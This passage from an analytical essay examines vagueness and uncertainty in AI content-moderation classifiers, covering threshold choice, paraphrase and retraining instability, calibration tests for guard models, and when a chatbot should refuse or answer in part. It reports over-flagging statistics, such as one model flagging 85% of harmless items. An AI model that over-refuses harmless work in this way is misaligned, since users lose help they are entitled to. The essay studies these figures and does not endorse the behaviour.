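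The harm from allowing content may not rise in proportion to the content's severity. Half of the steps for making a poisonous gas may be useless without the rest, so the harm from allowing a partial answer stays low until most of the steps are included, then climbs steeply. A merged score will block too many of these partial answers. In a chat room for young children, a mildly sexual remark from an adult may already cause most of the harm that a more explicit one would, and a merged score will let too many such remarks through.

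Degrees of membership have no natural unit, so a developer could stretch the scale until losses form a straight line when plotted against it. On the stretched scale, message B moves from 0.5 to 0.06 and message A stays at 0.5, so a threshold of 0.1 classifies both correctly. But the score then measures expected loss, and it has to change whenever the losses do, for example when a school adopts a classifier built for a gaming forum. The developer also has to stretch the scale before anyone averages over contexts, so a customer who receives only the merged score can't do it.

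### What happens close to the threshold

Even with a well-chosen threshold, some nearly identical messages get opposite treatment. If the classifier scored the row of insults perfectly, this would happen to just one pair of neighbours, but real scores contain errors. Suppose two neighbours should score 0.005 above and 0.005 below the threshold, and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The system will then block one and post the other about half the time, and in about 21% of all cases it will block the milder message and post the harsher one.

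Rewording a reply can also move its score across the threshold. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested six open guard models on chatbot replies. They had a language model paraphrase each reply, kept the paraphrases that it judged to have the same meaning, and counted how often at least one of them crossed a threshold of 0.5. This happened to 24% to 83% of the replies that originally scored between 0.25 and 0.75, depending on the guard model, but to fewer than 1% of those that a guard model had confidently called safe.

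Vagueness can explain many of the flips in the middle of the score range, where a small change of wording may make a reply slightly worse, but not why 36% to 75% of the replies that the models had classified as unsafe with high confidence also flipped. Percentages such as 50, 60 and 75 suggest that this group was small. One guard model gave a safety score of 0.98 to "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" and 0.41 to "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations", although both are harmless refusals.

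Pinneri and Louizos reduced the flips by training each model to give all paraphrases of a reply about the same score. Using the average of the paraphrases' scores as the target often produced the fewest flips, but it made the models less accurate because it pushed scores towards "safe". A more cautious target allowed more flips but improved accuracy by about 2.5% on average. Operators shouldn't judge a classifier by stability alone, because one that labels every reply "safe" would never flip.

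Rewording the policy can also change the verdict. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, gave language models a safety policy and logs of AI agents at work, and asked whether each agent had behaved safely. They then reworded the policy in ways that three people had certified did not change its meaning. Moving the exceptions to the front changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, on top of those that changed when the same model was given the same prompt again.

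One of the benchmarks gives every log a strict and a lenient human label. The two labels differ for about 10% of logs, which is a rough measure of how many cases are borderline. Weng and colleagues oversampled these logs and found that, when logs were rewritten without changing their meaning, 18% to 43% of each model's changed verdicts were on clear cases. Those percentages include ordinary variation between runs. For GPT-5.6-sol, the largest model tested, the figure was 31%, even though rewrites changed its verdicts no more often than repeated runs did.

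Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, nearly all from unsafe to safe. The models were therefore following the policy, and the verdict on many logs depended on how strict the policy's writers had chosen to be.

### When equally accurate models disagree

A developer who trains the same classifier twice can get different verdicts on the same message. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens. They trained a toxicity classifier 40 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the model's starting point and the order of its training examples. They kept the 35 versions whose error rates were close to that of a published model, then ran them on four datasets of toxic and harmless statements.

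For 34.2% of the statements, at least two of the 35 versions of the first classifier disagreed. Pairs of versions disagreed on 8.3% on average. For a second classifier, trained 20 times with 16 versions kept, the figures were 23.9% and 6.9%. In datasets with several human labels per sentence, the versions disagreed more on unclear sentences, where at least one person had dissented. But they also disagreed on some sentences that everyone had labelled the same way, which vagueness can't easily explain.

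On a typical disputed statement, about 14% of the versions gave a different answer from the other 86%, or roughly five against thirty. Gomez and colleagues therefore go too far when they compare the classifier to a judge who flips a coin in 34% of cases. The 34.2% would also tend to grow with more versions, because one differing version is enough to make a statement disputed. The 8.3% is the better guide to how much retraining would change. Some of the disagreement also came from poor performance, since the published model that set the standard was only 58% accurate on one of the four datasets.

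The researchers respond that the randomness is wrong in itself, whatever the numbers. They also found that it affected groups unequally. Versions of the first classifier disagreed on about 35% of anti-LGBTQ statements and about 30% of statements attacking women or men.

The classifiers in that experiment are now old, and more recent studies have compared different models instead of different seeds. In Weng and colleagues' experiments, pairs of models agreed on 63% to 88% of the logs. *xList-Hate* (2026) cites earlier research in which language models often disagreed markedly about hate speech. These results show that newer models haven't converged on one boundary, but they don't replicate the 2024 figures, because two companies' models differ in far more than a seed.

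*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* reports that two models applying the same written policy cited similar rules to justify their verdicts when they agreed, and different rules when they disagreed. People choosing the better of two conflicting verdicts agreed with each other only a little more than chance would predict (κ = 0.27), so the "right" verdict was often unclear to them too.

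Human moderators also disagree. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) examined 4.3 million entries in the moderation logs of 24 Reddit communities and found that moderators disputed one case in seven. Many disputes were about trolling or coordinated raids, where the user's intent was hard to see. Those cases resemble message A more than message B, and drawing a better line through the borderline cases wouldn't have settled them.

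### The case for drawing a line anyway

A speed limit of 30 miles per hour treats 30 and 31 differently, although nobody believes danger begins between them. With a fixed limit, drivers know in advance what the law allows, people driving at the same speed are treated the same, and the police need only a speed camera to enforce it. A law against "driving too fast" would avoid the arbitrary number but lose most of these advantages.

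A blocking threshold has only some of the advantages of a speed limit. It is easy to enforce, but it is less predictable, because people can't see a message's harm score as they write it the way drivers can see their speed. It also doesn't guarantee equal treatment if a paraphrase can move the score across the threshold. Operators can recover some of the predictability by defining what is allowed in a written policy, with examples, and using the threshold to enforce it. People can follow a rule such as "Calling a colleague a clown is allowed, but calling one vermin isn't."

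MacFarlane, in *Vagueness as Indecision*, explains when a sharp line makes sense. His example is a new worker in an apple-sorting plant who can see exactly how big each apple is. When the supervisor points to an apple 84 mm across and says "That's a large one", the worker learns nothing about its size. The supervisor is proposing that they both count apples that size or larger as large. The supervisor could add that an apple of 83 mm isn't large. This would make sense if every apple has to go into one crate or the other, the sorting has to be consistent, and the workers know from the start which criteria are useful and can apply them.

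Moderation meets the first two conditions, since a forum has to post or block each message and should do so consistently. It often fails the third, because moderators discover new kinds of insult as they go. MacFarlane describes a college admissions office that starts with the clear cases and waits to set a minimum test score until it has seen all the applicants. If many applicants cluster around one score and the next best are far below, the office has a reason to set the minimum just below the cluster. A moderation team can do the same by collecting real messages first and looking for a gap, because a threshold with few messages near it separates fewer pairs of nearly identical messages.

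### Why the line is a decision

*Indeterminacy as Indecision* (MacFarlane 2020) argues that vagueness is indecision about where to draw lines. On this view, people who know everything about message B and still hesitate haven't yet decided what to count as abusive. Vague statements express both beliefs about the facts and plans for drawing boundaries. If a moderator tells someone who hasn't read message B that it is abusive, the listener learns something about the message. If the listener has already read the whole conversation, the moderator is proposing where to draw the line.

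Williams's companion paper, also called *Vagueness as Indecision*, considers the idea that asking whether a borderline case is red or large is really asking whether to treat it as red or large. It borrows Daniel Elstein's example of a meringue recipe that says to add sugar when the egg whites just form stiff peaks. The right moment is whenever adding the sugar will produce good meringues, and it would be perverse to keep asking whether the egg whites have *really* just formed stiff peaks. Similarly, once moderators know all about message B, they can ask whether treating it like clear abuse would do more good than harm.

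A forum can treat a message as harmful only to a degree. Williams points out that people can treat something as red in some respects and not in others, or to a greater or lesser extent. Similarly, a forum could hide message B behind a warning without counting it towards a suspension, or show it to fewer people. If it has such options, the forum may not need a single threshold between applying every restriction and applying none.

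Some thresholds are unacceptable even though choosing one is a decision. A paint shop can put reddish-orange paint on the red shelf or the orange one, but not with the greens. The justification a threshold needs also depends on the stakes. Williams imagines that criminals could split in two, and that Wales and Scotland adopt different customs about which of the resulting people to punish. A local custom can settle which apples count as large, but not whether it is right to imprison someone. Similarly, the need to draw a line somewhere may be a good enough reason for hiding a mild insult, but for a permanent ban or a report to the police, the operator needs moral reasons for putting the line in that particular place.

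An operator who picks a threshold of 0.8 can't claim to have discovered where "abusive" begins. Epistemicists, who hold that the word has a sharp boundary we can't locate, will object that the threshold may miss it. Moderators need to decide only how the forum will treat a message. The recipient of an insult might object more forcefully that moderators don't get to decide whether someone was abused. Their notice to the recipient can therefore explain the forum's decision without declaring that no abuse took place.

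This also helps explain the problem with letting a random seed set the line. Williams describes a plan to count apples over 15 cm as large if a coin lands heads, and only those over 20 cm if it lands tails. He sees nothing wrong with this as a way of arranging behaviour, and the plant's board could toss a coin to choose its rule. A forum could likewise train one classifier, check where its line falls and adopt it. If the forum instead retrains every month without checking, it is in effect tossing the coin again each time, and the line moves without anyone deciding to move it.

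### A procedure for setting the threshold

1. **Fix the costs.** For each category, choose a few reference messages: one clearly harmful, one clearly harmless and several borderline. Estimate what allowing and blocking each would cost, counting one ordinary message wrongly blocked as 1. If the borderline costs are far from a straight line, don't use a merged score.
2. **Set a cut for severity.** Below this cut, the system allows a message however certain it is that the message fits the category, because blocking would cost more than it prevents. Message B falls below it. For a message like A, use the severity of the harmful reading and leave its probability to the next step.
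3. **Set a cut for probability at each severity level above that.** The standard rule applies here, because the policy has now settled which messages count and only the facts are in doubt. The graver the harm, the lower the cut should be, unlike in Google's rule of blocking when either score reaches a fixed level.

| Cost of a miss (wrong block = 1) | Block when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|
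| 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 0.10 |
| 99 | 0.01 |

4. **List the items near the line.** Collect real messages just above and just below each cut, paraphrase them, and run them through a second version of the classifier. Record which verdicts change, and look for pairs where the system blocks the milder message and allows the harsher one. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) makes the case for studying the actions a system takes at a fixed setting, since a classifier with good accuracy can still behave badly once its scores trigger actions. If many verdicts change, the operator can move the cut to a quieter part of the scale or add a middle band.
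5. **Record the line as a decision, with reasons.** Write down who made it, the costs they assumed, the versions of the policy and the classifier, and the nearest cases on each side. Anyone who disagrees can then challenge the costs or the reasons.
6. **Say when the line will change.** Set a review date, and name the events that would bring it forward, such as a new classifier or a rise in successful appeals. Between reviews, keep the line where it is, because people can't follow a rule that keeps moving. Apply a new line only to new messages.

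The entry for messages like B might read: "We allow mild name-calling between colleagues of equal rank because blocking it would annoy more people than it would protect. We block the same words from a manager to a junior colleague, who may not feel free to object. We will review this policy in six months, or sooner if recipients report more than 2% of these messages."

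## What calibration tests show and what they miss

The standard rule for setting a threshold works only if scores behave like probabilities. An operator who blocks messages scoring above 0.1 assumes that about one in ten messages with a score of 0.1 is a real threat. Calibration tests check this by comparing scores with labels. They work well when every item has a correct label that can be looked up, and much less well for borderline cases.

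### Calibration error and the Brier score

The most common measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. A tester sorts the items into bins by score, for example 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on. For each bin, the tester finds the gap between the average score and the fraction of items labelled "harmful", then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |average score in bin b − label frequency in bin b|,

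where n_b is the number of items in bin b and N is the total. Suppose 30 items have an average score of 0.85 and 21 of them are harmful, while another 70 items have an average score of 0.05 and 7 of them are harmful. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.08.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between each score and its label, counting "harmful" as 1 and "harmless" as 0. For a score of 0.9, the squared difference is 0.01 if the item is harmful and 0.81 if it isn't. Unlike ECE, the Brier score improves when a classifier is better at telling harmful items from harmless ones. If half of the items in a test are harmful, a program that gives every item 0.5 has an ECE of 0, even though it can't tell them apart. Its Brier score is 0.25, while a perfect classifier's is 0.

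Neither measure can distinguish vagueness from uncertainty. Take 200 messages like A, the possible threat, and 200 like B, the clown insult, all with a score of 0.5. Investigators find that 100 of the messages like A were real threats and 100 were quotations. One rater reads each message like B in full context and calls 100 of them abusive. Both sets have an ECE of 0. Both also have a Brier score of 0.25, because a score of 0.5 costs 0.25 whichever label the item gets. (Real samples would rarely split exactly in half. With 200 items, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.03.)

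If the classifier could read the surrounding conversations, its Brier score on messages like A could fall to 0. Its score on messages like B would stay at 0.25, because one rater's verdict on a middling insult is close to a coin toss.

A second label for each message is enough to tell the two sets apart. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) extends calibration to several labels per item, with ordinary calibration as the special case of one label. If two raters judge every message in context, they will agree on all 200 messages like A. On the messages like B, they will disagree about 100 times if they choose independently. A classifier that predicts only the chance of one "harmful" label can't get both patterns right. The paper points out that some outcomes, such as a patient's health, happen only once, so nobody can collect a second label. Second labels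 are easier to get in moderation, because another person can always read the same conversation.

### Safety-Flag

In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested language models as moderators on seven public benchmarks, which cover harmful replies, harmless requests that sound dangerous, immoral actions, jailbreak attempts, a broad set of safety categories, offensive dialogue and toxic statements about social groups. Hu took 198 to 200 items from each benchmark, about half of them harmful, and asked every model the same question, whether to flag the content.

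The main comparison covers six general-purpose open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, released between 2023 and 2025. Hu ranks five of them and reports Qwen2.5-32B separately because it ran at mixed numerical precision. In the table, a false alarm is a harmless item the model flagged, and a miss is a harmful item it didn't flag.

| Model | False alarms | Misses | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling | Errors on all items | Errors on the most confident half |
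|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (unranked) | 19% | 9% | 0.126 | 0.038 | 14% | 4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% | 0.168 | 0.037 | 17% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 26% | 0.195 | 0.051 | 21% | 8% |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 10% | 0.197 | 0.035 | 26% | 12% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% | 0.127 | 0.048 | 32% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% | 0.368 | 0.118 | 46% | 33% |

Among the five ranked models, ECE ranges from 0.127 for OLMo, the best calibrated, to 0.368 for Llama. Yet OLMo misses 54% of harmful items. A model can miss many harmful items and still have a low ECE if it isn't very confident when it labels them safe. OLMo can also be a better choice than Qwen2.5-32B. If 5% of content is harmful, and missing harmful content is as bad as flagging safe content, OLMo's error rates imply mistakes on about 12% of items, compared with 18% for Qwen2.5-32B.

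Averaging also hides which items a model is poorly calibrated on. Llama's ECE is 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on harmless ones, because it flags nearly everything with high confidence. OLMo has the opposite problem, with an ECE of 0.310 on harmful items and 0.063 on harmless ones.

Hu's ECE compares a model's confidence in its verdict with how often the verdict is right, rather than comparing the harm score with the frequency of harm. A harm score of 0.1 counts as 90% confidence in "safe", so it goes into the same bin as a harm score of 0.9. Suppose 100 items score 0.9 and all are harmful, while another 100 score 0.1 and 20 are harmful. The verdicts are right for 180 of the 200 items, or 90%, so the ECE is 0. But 20% of the items scored 0.1 are harmful, twice the rate for a calibrated score, which matters a great deal to an operator with a threshold of 0.1. Operators who set thresholds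 far from 0.5 therefore need the ECE of the harm score itself.

All six models were overconfident. Temperature scaling, which divides a model's logits by a single number fitted on part of the data, reduced their ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The fitted temperatures ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama. A temperature of 9.0 changes a score of 0.99 to 0.62.

Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the scores or any verdict at a threshold of 0.5, so OLMo still misses 54% of harmful items. It does change verdicts at other thresholds. With OLMo's temperature, a score of 0.99 drops to 0.85, so a system that blocks at 0.9 would now post the message unless the operator also converted the threshold. A score of exactly 0.5 stays the same at any temperature, so temperature scaling can't separate message A from message B.

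**Abstention.** Hu also measured error rates when each model classified only the items it was most confident about and left the rest to people. Gemma's error rate fell from 17% on all items to 8% on its most confident half, while OLMo's fell only from 32% to 25%. For every model, leaving out the least confident half gave an error rate 7 to 14 percentage points lower than leaving out a random half. OLMo gained the least, despite its low ECE, because its confidence is a poor guide to which of its verdicts are wrong.

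Four guard models raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models and had better average calibration. However, ShieldGemma missed 50% of harmful items and Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four kinds of harm, so many of its misses may be due to a narrower definition of "harmful" rather than poor detection.

### Which items entered the test

Hu leaves out some of the most informative items for a study of vagueness. In ToxiGen, the benchmark of statements about groups, people rated toxicity from 1 to 5. Hu counts ratings of 4 and 5 as harmful and ratings of 1 and 2 as harmless, and excludes every statement rated 3. This gives cleaner labels, but a classifier could score all the excluded statements at 0.99 or all at 0.01 without affecting the results.

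The other benchmarks probably still contain borderline items, each with a single label. Oesterling and colleagues found that language models disagreed when rating items in BeaverTails and WildGuard, two of Hu's sources. The disputed items included slightly unethical replies and requests that set up hypothetical scenarios. Hu's benchmark therefore removes borderline cases in one place and treats them as clear cases elsewhere, so we can't tell from its overall ECE how models score them.

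Hu checked the labels by having two language models judge 150 items from the other six benchmarks. Overall, the models agreed well with the benchmark labels (κ = 0.89 and 0.87). On Aegis, which has a broad set of safety categories, they agreed much less with the labels (0.68 and 0.61) but strongly with each other (0.91). Vagueness would probably have made the two models disagree with each other too, so a difference between Aegis's policy and Hu's is a likelier explanation, though 25 items per benchmark is a small sample.

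The ECE also depends on the test's even split between harmful and harmless items, so it may not apply to an operator's traffic. Suppose a score of 0.9 is perfectly calibrated on a test where half of the items are harmful, so the odds of harm at that score are 9 to 1. If only 1% of an operator's traffic is harmful, and the harmful and harmless items otherwise resemble those in the test, the odds fall to 9 × 1/99, or 1 to 11. Only one in twelve items with that score would then be harmful. A temperature fitted on balanced data won't correct this, so operators need to test calibration on a sample of their own traffic.

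### The earlier audit of guard models

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) had already documented overconfidence in tests of nine guard models on twelve benchmarks. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.144 for requests and 0.114 for replies, and several models gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence. The study left out commercial moderation services because their scores "cannot be simply interpreted as probability".

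Calibration also varied with the source of the text. On replies to jailbreak attempts, the original Llama Guard had an ECE of 0.105 when Llama 2 wrote the reply and 0.494 when the model Solar did. WildGuard was very accurate on jailbreak requests but had an ECE of 0.349 on them. Liu and colleagues tried three corrections, including temperature scaling, and none worked for every model and benchmark. One correction scores an empty input to measure a model's default bias toward one verdict, then adjusts for that bias. It improved several models' calibration on requests but nearly tripled the average ECE of MD-Judge, the best-calibrated model on replies.

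More recent guards still have noticeable calibration errors. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, report an average ECE of 0.088 for their own guard and 0.138 for Qwen3Guard, a family of guards from the Qwen developers. Their guard hides parts of a text and measures how well it can fill them in, first assuming the text is safe and then assuming it is unsafe. It converts the difference into a probability by treating safe and unsafe texts as equally common. The test labels were still "safe" or "unsafe", so a low ECE doesn't show that the guard handles vague cases well.

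### Scoring against rater shares

The obvious fix is to compare scores with the share of raters who call each item harmful. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, show why majority labels are a poor standard. Suppose 60% of raters call each of a thousand comments abusive, and a classifier correctly scores them all at 0.6. The majority label is "abusive" every time, so the classifier has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.4. Reducing that error would require scores that no longer match the share of raters.

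They showed this on a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, in which each item had originally divided a small group of raters and then received 100 more votes. A perfect predictor of the votes had an ECE of 0.25, while an ordinary language model that was right 74% of the time had an ECE of 0.14. The worse predictor of human judgement therefore scored better on the conventional test, because the test takes the majority vote as the truth. If each item's label were one randomly chosen vote, the perfect predictor would have an ECE near 0.

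ECE computed with single votes can hide large errors. If one comment has a rater share of 0.9 and another 0.1, scoring both at 0.5 matches the average exactly but misses each comment's share by 0.4. Baan and colleagues therefore measure the distance between the model's prediction and the votes for each item. With two labels, this distance is |s − r|, where s is the score and r the rater share. Temperature scaling reduced the language model's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03 but reduced its average distance from the votes only from 0.26 to 0.22. Most of the apparent improvement therefore came from matching the averages better rather than predicting individual items better.

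*Calibrate, Don't Retrain* reports more encouraging results for moderation. On datasets about cyberbullying, abuse and irony, correcting an existing model's output produced most of the improvement in matching raters' judgements, and retraining on those judgements added little. The results may differ partly because fitting corrections to majority labels serves a different purpose from fitting them to the full range of judgements.

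Whether the repair separates message A from message B depends on what the raters saw. The table is based on the assumption that raters who see only the text split evenly on both messages.

| Measure for a score of 0.5 | Messages like A | Messages like B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, one label each | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score, one label each | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average distance from rater share, text only | 0 | 0 |
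| Average distance from rater share, context shown | 0.5 | 0 |

With context, the rater share for a message like A is either 1 or 0, so a score of 0.5 is always off by 0.5. For a classifier that reads only the text, this gap measures missing information rather than a mistake. An operator can reduce the gap by supplying more context. For messages like B, the gap is already 0.

Some tests use rater shares but convert them to yes-or-no labels at the last step. Wróbel and colleagues train their classifiers on shares, but test them against labels set by a 60% cutoff and count a score of at least 0.5 as a positive prediction. If four out of seven raters call a text hateful and the classifier correctly predicts 0.57, the evaluation records a false alarm. They don't report how well their raters agree, arguing that the usual statistics assume a single correct label, but their own accuracy figures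 rely on the same assumption.

Rater shares can also be used to test individual verdicts. *Crowd-Calibrator* (2024) estimates how a crowd would vote and has the classifier abstain when its output is too far from that estimate. On message B, a classifier score of 0.5 would exactly match an evenly divided crowd, so the classifier would give a verdict on a case that nobody can settle. One version of the method prevents this by adding a penalty for low confidence.

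A rater share isn't necessarily the probability that the raters are right, and *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) treats the match between the two as something to test. When 60% of people choose an answer on each of many questions, the shares are calibrated only if those answers are correct about 60% of the time. A developer could run this test on messages like A by investigating which threats were real. The test can't be run on messages like B, because they have no answer key, even if epistemicists are right that a correct answer exists.

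### When the standard itself is vague

The share of raters who call a text abusive depends on which raters the tester asks and on the instructions they receive. Counting votes therefore may not fully avoid the problem of vagueness, even though it doesn't require anyone to decide where abuse begins.

More raters reduce only sampling error. With n independent raters and a true share of r, the standard error is √(r(1 − r)/n). At a share of 0.5, this is about 0.22 with five raters and 0.05 with 100. Small panels also make an accurate classifier look inaccurate. If the classifier correctly predicts a share of 0.5, it will appear to be off by about 0.19 on average with five raters and 0.04 with 100.

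Suppose that 30% of senior managers would call message B abusive, and 70% of new employees would. Asking a thousand people in each group would estimate both rates accurately, but it wouldn't settle whether a classifier's score should be 0.3 or 0.7. Combining the groups in equal numbers gives 0.5, which describes neither group, and a different mixture would give a different standard.

*Calibrate, Don't Retrain* found a milder version of this problem in an irony dataset that recorded the raters' gender. A model that predicted the distribution of judgements matched both men's and women's judgements better than one trained on majority labels, but the gap between the groups remained. A model that gives one prediction per comment can't match both groups when they judge the comment differently.

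Raters' instructions matter as much as the choice of raters. Raters can give their own opinion or apply a written rubric, and someone who finds message B offensive may still mark it "not abusive" because the rubric exempts mild teasing. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a benchmark for models that moderate images and text according to written rules, used raters who knew how to interpret policies and trained them on a shared set of examples. The training taught them when to treat a case as underdetermined, without forcing them to agree on ambiguous cases. This is better than making raters guess, but different examples could teach a different standard for "underdetermined".

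Borderline cases themselves have no sharp edge, a problem philosophers call higher-order vagueness. In the row of a hundred insults, message 1 is clearly abusive and message 50 is borderline, but nobody can identify the first borderline message, just as nobody can identify the last abusive one. Defining "abusive" by rater shares has the same problem. If a message is abusive when at least half of suitable raters would say so, someone has to decide who is suitable. Raters should understand the language, know something about offices and take the task seriously, and each of these comes in degrees. Some of the difference between pools may come from values rather than vagueness, since managers and new employees may value different things. But even people who agreed on whose values should count could disagree about who was suitable.

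Degree theories face a similar objection. They replace the single line between "abusive" and "not abusive" with a scale of truth values, but this creates a boundary at every point on the scale. If message B is abusive to degree 0.5, something has to make it 0.5 and not 0.51. According to Williams, Smith defends his degree theory by arguing that many assignments of degrees are equally acceptable and that nothing in the way people use the word picks out one of them. Smith doesn't regard this as more vagueness, and he thinks "acceptable" isn't vague either. Williams doubts that this reply is complete, because linguists' actual theories of meaning use ordinary vague words to say what words refer to. Even if Williams is right, Smith's reply is useful for testing classifiers, because it implies that when several degrees are equally acceptable, a score shouldn't count as wrong for matching one of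 them instead of another.

### Middle bands

Another way to handle borderline cases is to give them their own label. Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes guards that label content "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial". The third label covers content whose harmfulness may depend on context or that developers might reasonably classify differently for their own applications. Messages A and B both fit this label, so an operator who sees it won't know whether to look for more context or make a policy decision.

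People and models had labelled too few examples "controversial", so the Qwen Team produced more automatically. They divided the training data in half and trained two models on each half, using different mixtures of safe and unsafe examples so that one model tended to label items "safe" and the other "unsafe". Each pair then labelled the other half, and the team marked items "controversial" where the two models disagreed. The width of this middle band depends on how far the two mixtures differ. The team adjusted the mixtures using a validation set, but slightly different mixtures would have moved both edges of the band.

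Operators can use the guard in a strict mode, which counts controversial content as unsafe, or a loose mode, which counts it as safe. On the benchmarks for English requests, the choice greatly affects F1, a measure of accuracy out of 100 that penalises both misses and false alarms. The largest version scores 69 in strict mode and 83 in loose mode on ToxicChat, but 91 in strict mode and 76 in loose mode on Aegis. Evidently, the line between safe and unsafe differs between the two benchmarks.

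The Qwen3Guard report's average of 90.0 for this version uses whichever mode did better on each benchmark. Strict mode alone would average 86.2 and loose mode 86.3, both slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, a competing guard with only one mode. A developer who knows which policy to enforce can legitimately choose a mode in advance, but choosing after seeing the test labels gives Qwen3Guard an advantage its competitors didn't have.

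A middle band replaces one contested line with two. Suppose the band covers messages 35 to 65 in the row of insults. Someone must then explain why message 34 is unsafe while message 35 is only controversial, and justify the line at the other end too. Each additional band adds another line. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) sorts the combined verdicts of three guard models into five levels, from "safe core" through "boundary uncertain" to "unsafe core", so it has four lines. The researchers at least placed the disputed combinations by checking how often such items were labeled unsafe in existing datasets. But those labels were binary, so the new lines depend on old ones that were just as contestable.

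But a band can be useful even if its edges are somewhat arbitrary. People can sensibly plan a meeting for "the afternoon" without agreeing on when the afternoon ends. If a forum posts safe messages, adds a warning to controversial ones and blocks unsafe ones, it has two arbitrary lines instead of one, but a small error at either line only adds or removes a warning, or swaps a warning for a block, instead of blocking a message that should have been posted without one.

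Testers can check whether the exact limits of the borderline band affect the result of a calibration test. For example, they can define borderline items as those with rater shares from 0.3 to 0.7, then repeat the analysis with 0.2 to 0.8. If the same classifier does better under both definitions, they can choose it without knowing exactly where borderline cases begin. If the result changes, the evidence doesn't settle the choice.

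### Sets of probabilities and a vague "credence"

Epistemologists have a parallel dispute about degrees of belief, which they call credences. Mahtani's *Vagueness and Imprecise Credence* uses the example of how confident you are that her neighbour has a tin of sardines in the kitchen cupboard. You may be neither certain nor completely ignorant, but it seems absurd that your credence is exactly 0.352 and not 0.353. A popular response is to represent your state of mind with a set of probability functions, so that your credence covers a range, such as 0.2 to 0.8.

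Mahtani objects that a range of credences needs exact ends. If nothing about you makes your credence 0.352, it is hard to see what could make the bottom of the range exactly 0.2. Supporters of ranges could say that it is vague which credence functions belong to the set, but then they need one theory for the original problem and another for the ends of the range. They could also replace the set with a set of sets, and then replace that with something more complicated. But each replacement would also be too precise, which was their reason for giving up the single number.

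Mahtani instead keeps the single number and treats the word "credence" as vague, like "resting heart rate". There are many ways to rest, and heart rate varies between them, so it is never clearly true that someone's resting heart rate is exactly 75.38 beats per minute, although it is clearly true that it is above 20 and below 200. On the supervaluationist theory she adopts, each acceptable way of making "credence" precise gives a person exactly one number, and a claim about that person's credence is definitely true if it holds on all of these ways. "Acceptable" is vague too, as is the language used to explain it, and so on without end. She argues that this is harmless, because vagueness in the language of a theory is no reason to reject the theory.

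A defender of ranges could reply that both sides rely on a vague boundary, so the advantage of Mahtani's account is mainly simplicity. That seems fair, but her account also makes it easier to compare people's confidence. If your credence and mine are overlapping ranges, the ranges alone don't show which of us is more confident. Supporters of ranges can add a rule for matching up the functions in the two sets. Mahtani's account needs no extra rule, because each way of making "credence" precise applies to both of us at once, and I am definitely more confident than you if my number is higher on all of them.

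The same approach suits the phrase "the correct score for message B", although harm scores aren't credences. Each reasonable choice of raters and instructions gives one number. Only claims that hold for every such choice are safe to rely on. In practice, testers can try only a few choices, and they have to judge which ones are reasonable.

### What to report

A developer should therefore publish calibration results for all items together, for clear and borderline items separately, and for each pool of raters. Leaving out borderline items, as Hu does with ToxiGen's middle ratings, is acceptable only if readers can also see the results with those items included. The main analysis in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* excluded the 15.5% of cyberbullying comments for which no severity level won outright. Only 4.1% of the remaining comments had a unanimous severity rating, so results for clear items alone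 would have covered a small part of that dataset.

Suppose a developer tests two classifiers on 800 clear items and 200 borderline ones. A panel of professional moderators and a panel of ordinary users each rate every item with its context, and both panels are large enough to keep sampling error small. The figures are average distances between a classifier's scores and the rater share.

| Classifier and rater pool | Clear items | Borderline items | All items |
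|---|---|---|---|
| X, moderators | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| X, users | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Y, moderators | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Y, users | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.14 |

The developer should report a range of 0.08 to 0.12 for classifier X and name the two pools, because giving only the moderators' figure of 0.08 would suggest more precision than the evidence supports. The range for Y is 0.10 to 0.14. X is closer to the raters than Y in both pools, on both clear and borderline items, but because the ranges overlap, a reader who saw only them might conclude that the test couldn't separate the classifiers. The developer should therefore report the individual results next to the ranges, along with each classifier's misses and false alarms, the proportion of harmful items in the test, and the instructions the raters received.

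An operator with this table can choose X without deciding whether moderators or users set the right standard. If X had matched the moderators better and Y had matched the users better, the operator would have to decide whose judgement the system should follow, and more calibration tests wouldn't help with that decision.

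## Deciding whether to refuse a request

When a request gets a middling harm score, a chatbot can answer it fully, answer it in part, ask the user a question, or refuse and explain why. The best choice depends on whether the score is middling because a fact is missing or because a word is vague.

Suppose two users ask a chatbot for translations, and a classifier scores both requests 0.5. The first user wants message A, "Tonight I'm coming to your house to finish you", translated into Spanish. This user may want to threaten someone, or may be translating a game script. The second user wants a translation of message B, the clown insult, and pastes in the whole conversation with the colleague who will receive it.

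| Situation | Action that helps |
|---|---|
| A fact is missing and the user can supply it | Ask |
| A fact is missing and the user may lie about it | Answer in part, leaving out what mainly serves the harmful purpose |
| The facts are known but the word is vague | Follow a stated policy, or answer in part |
| The request is clearly harmful | Refuse with reasons |

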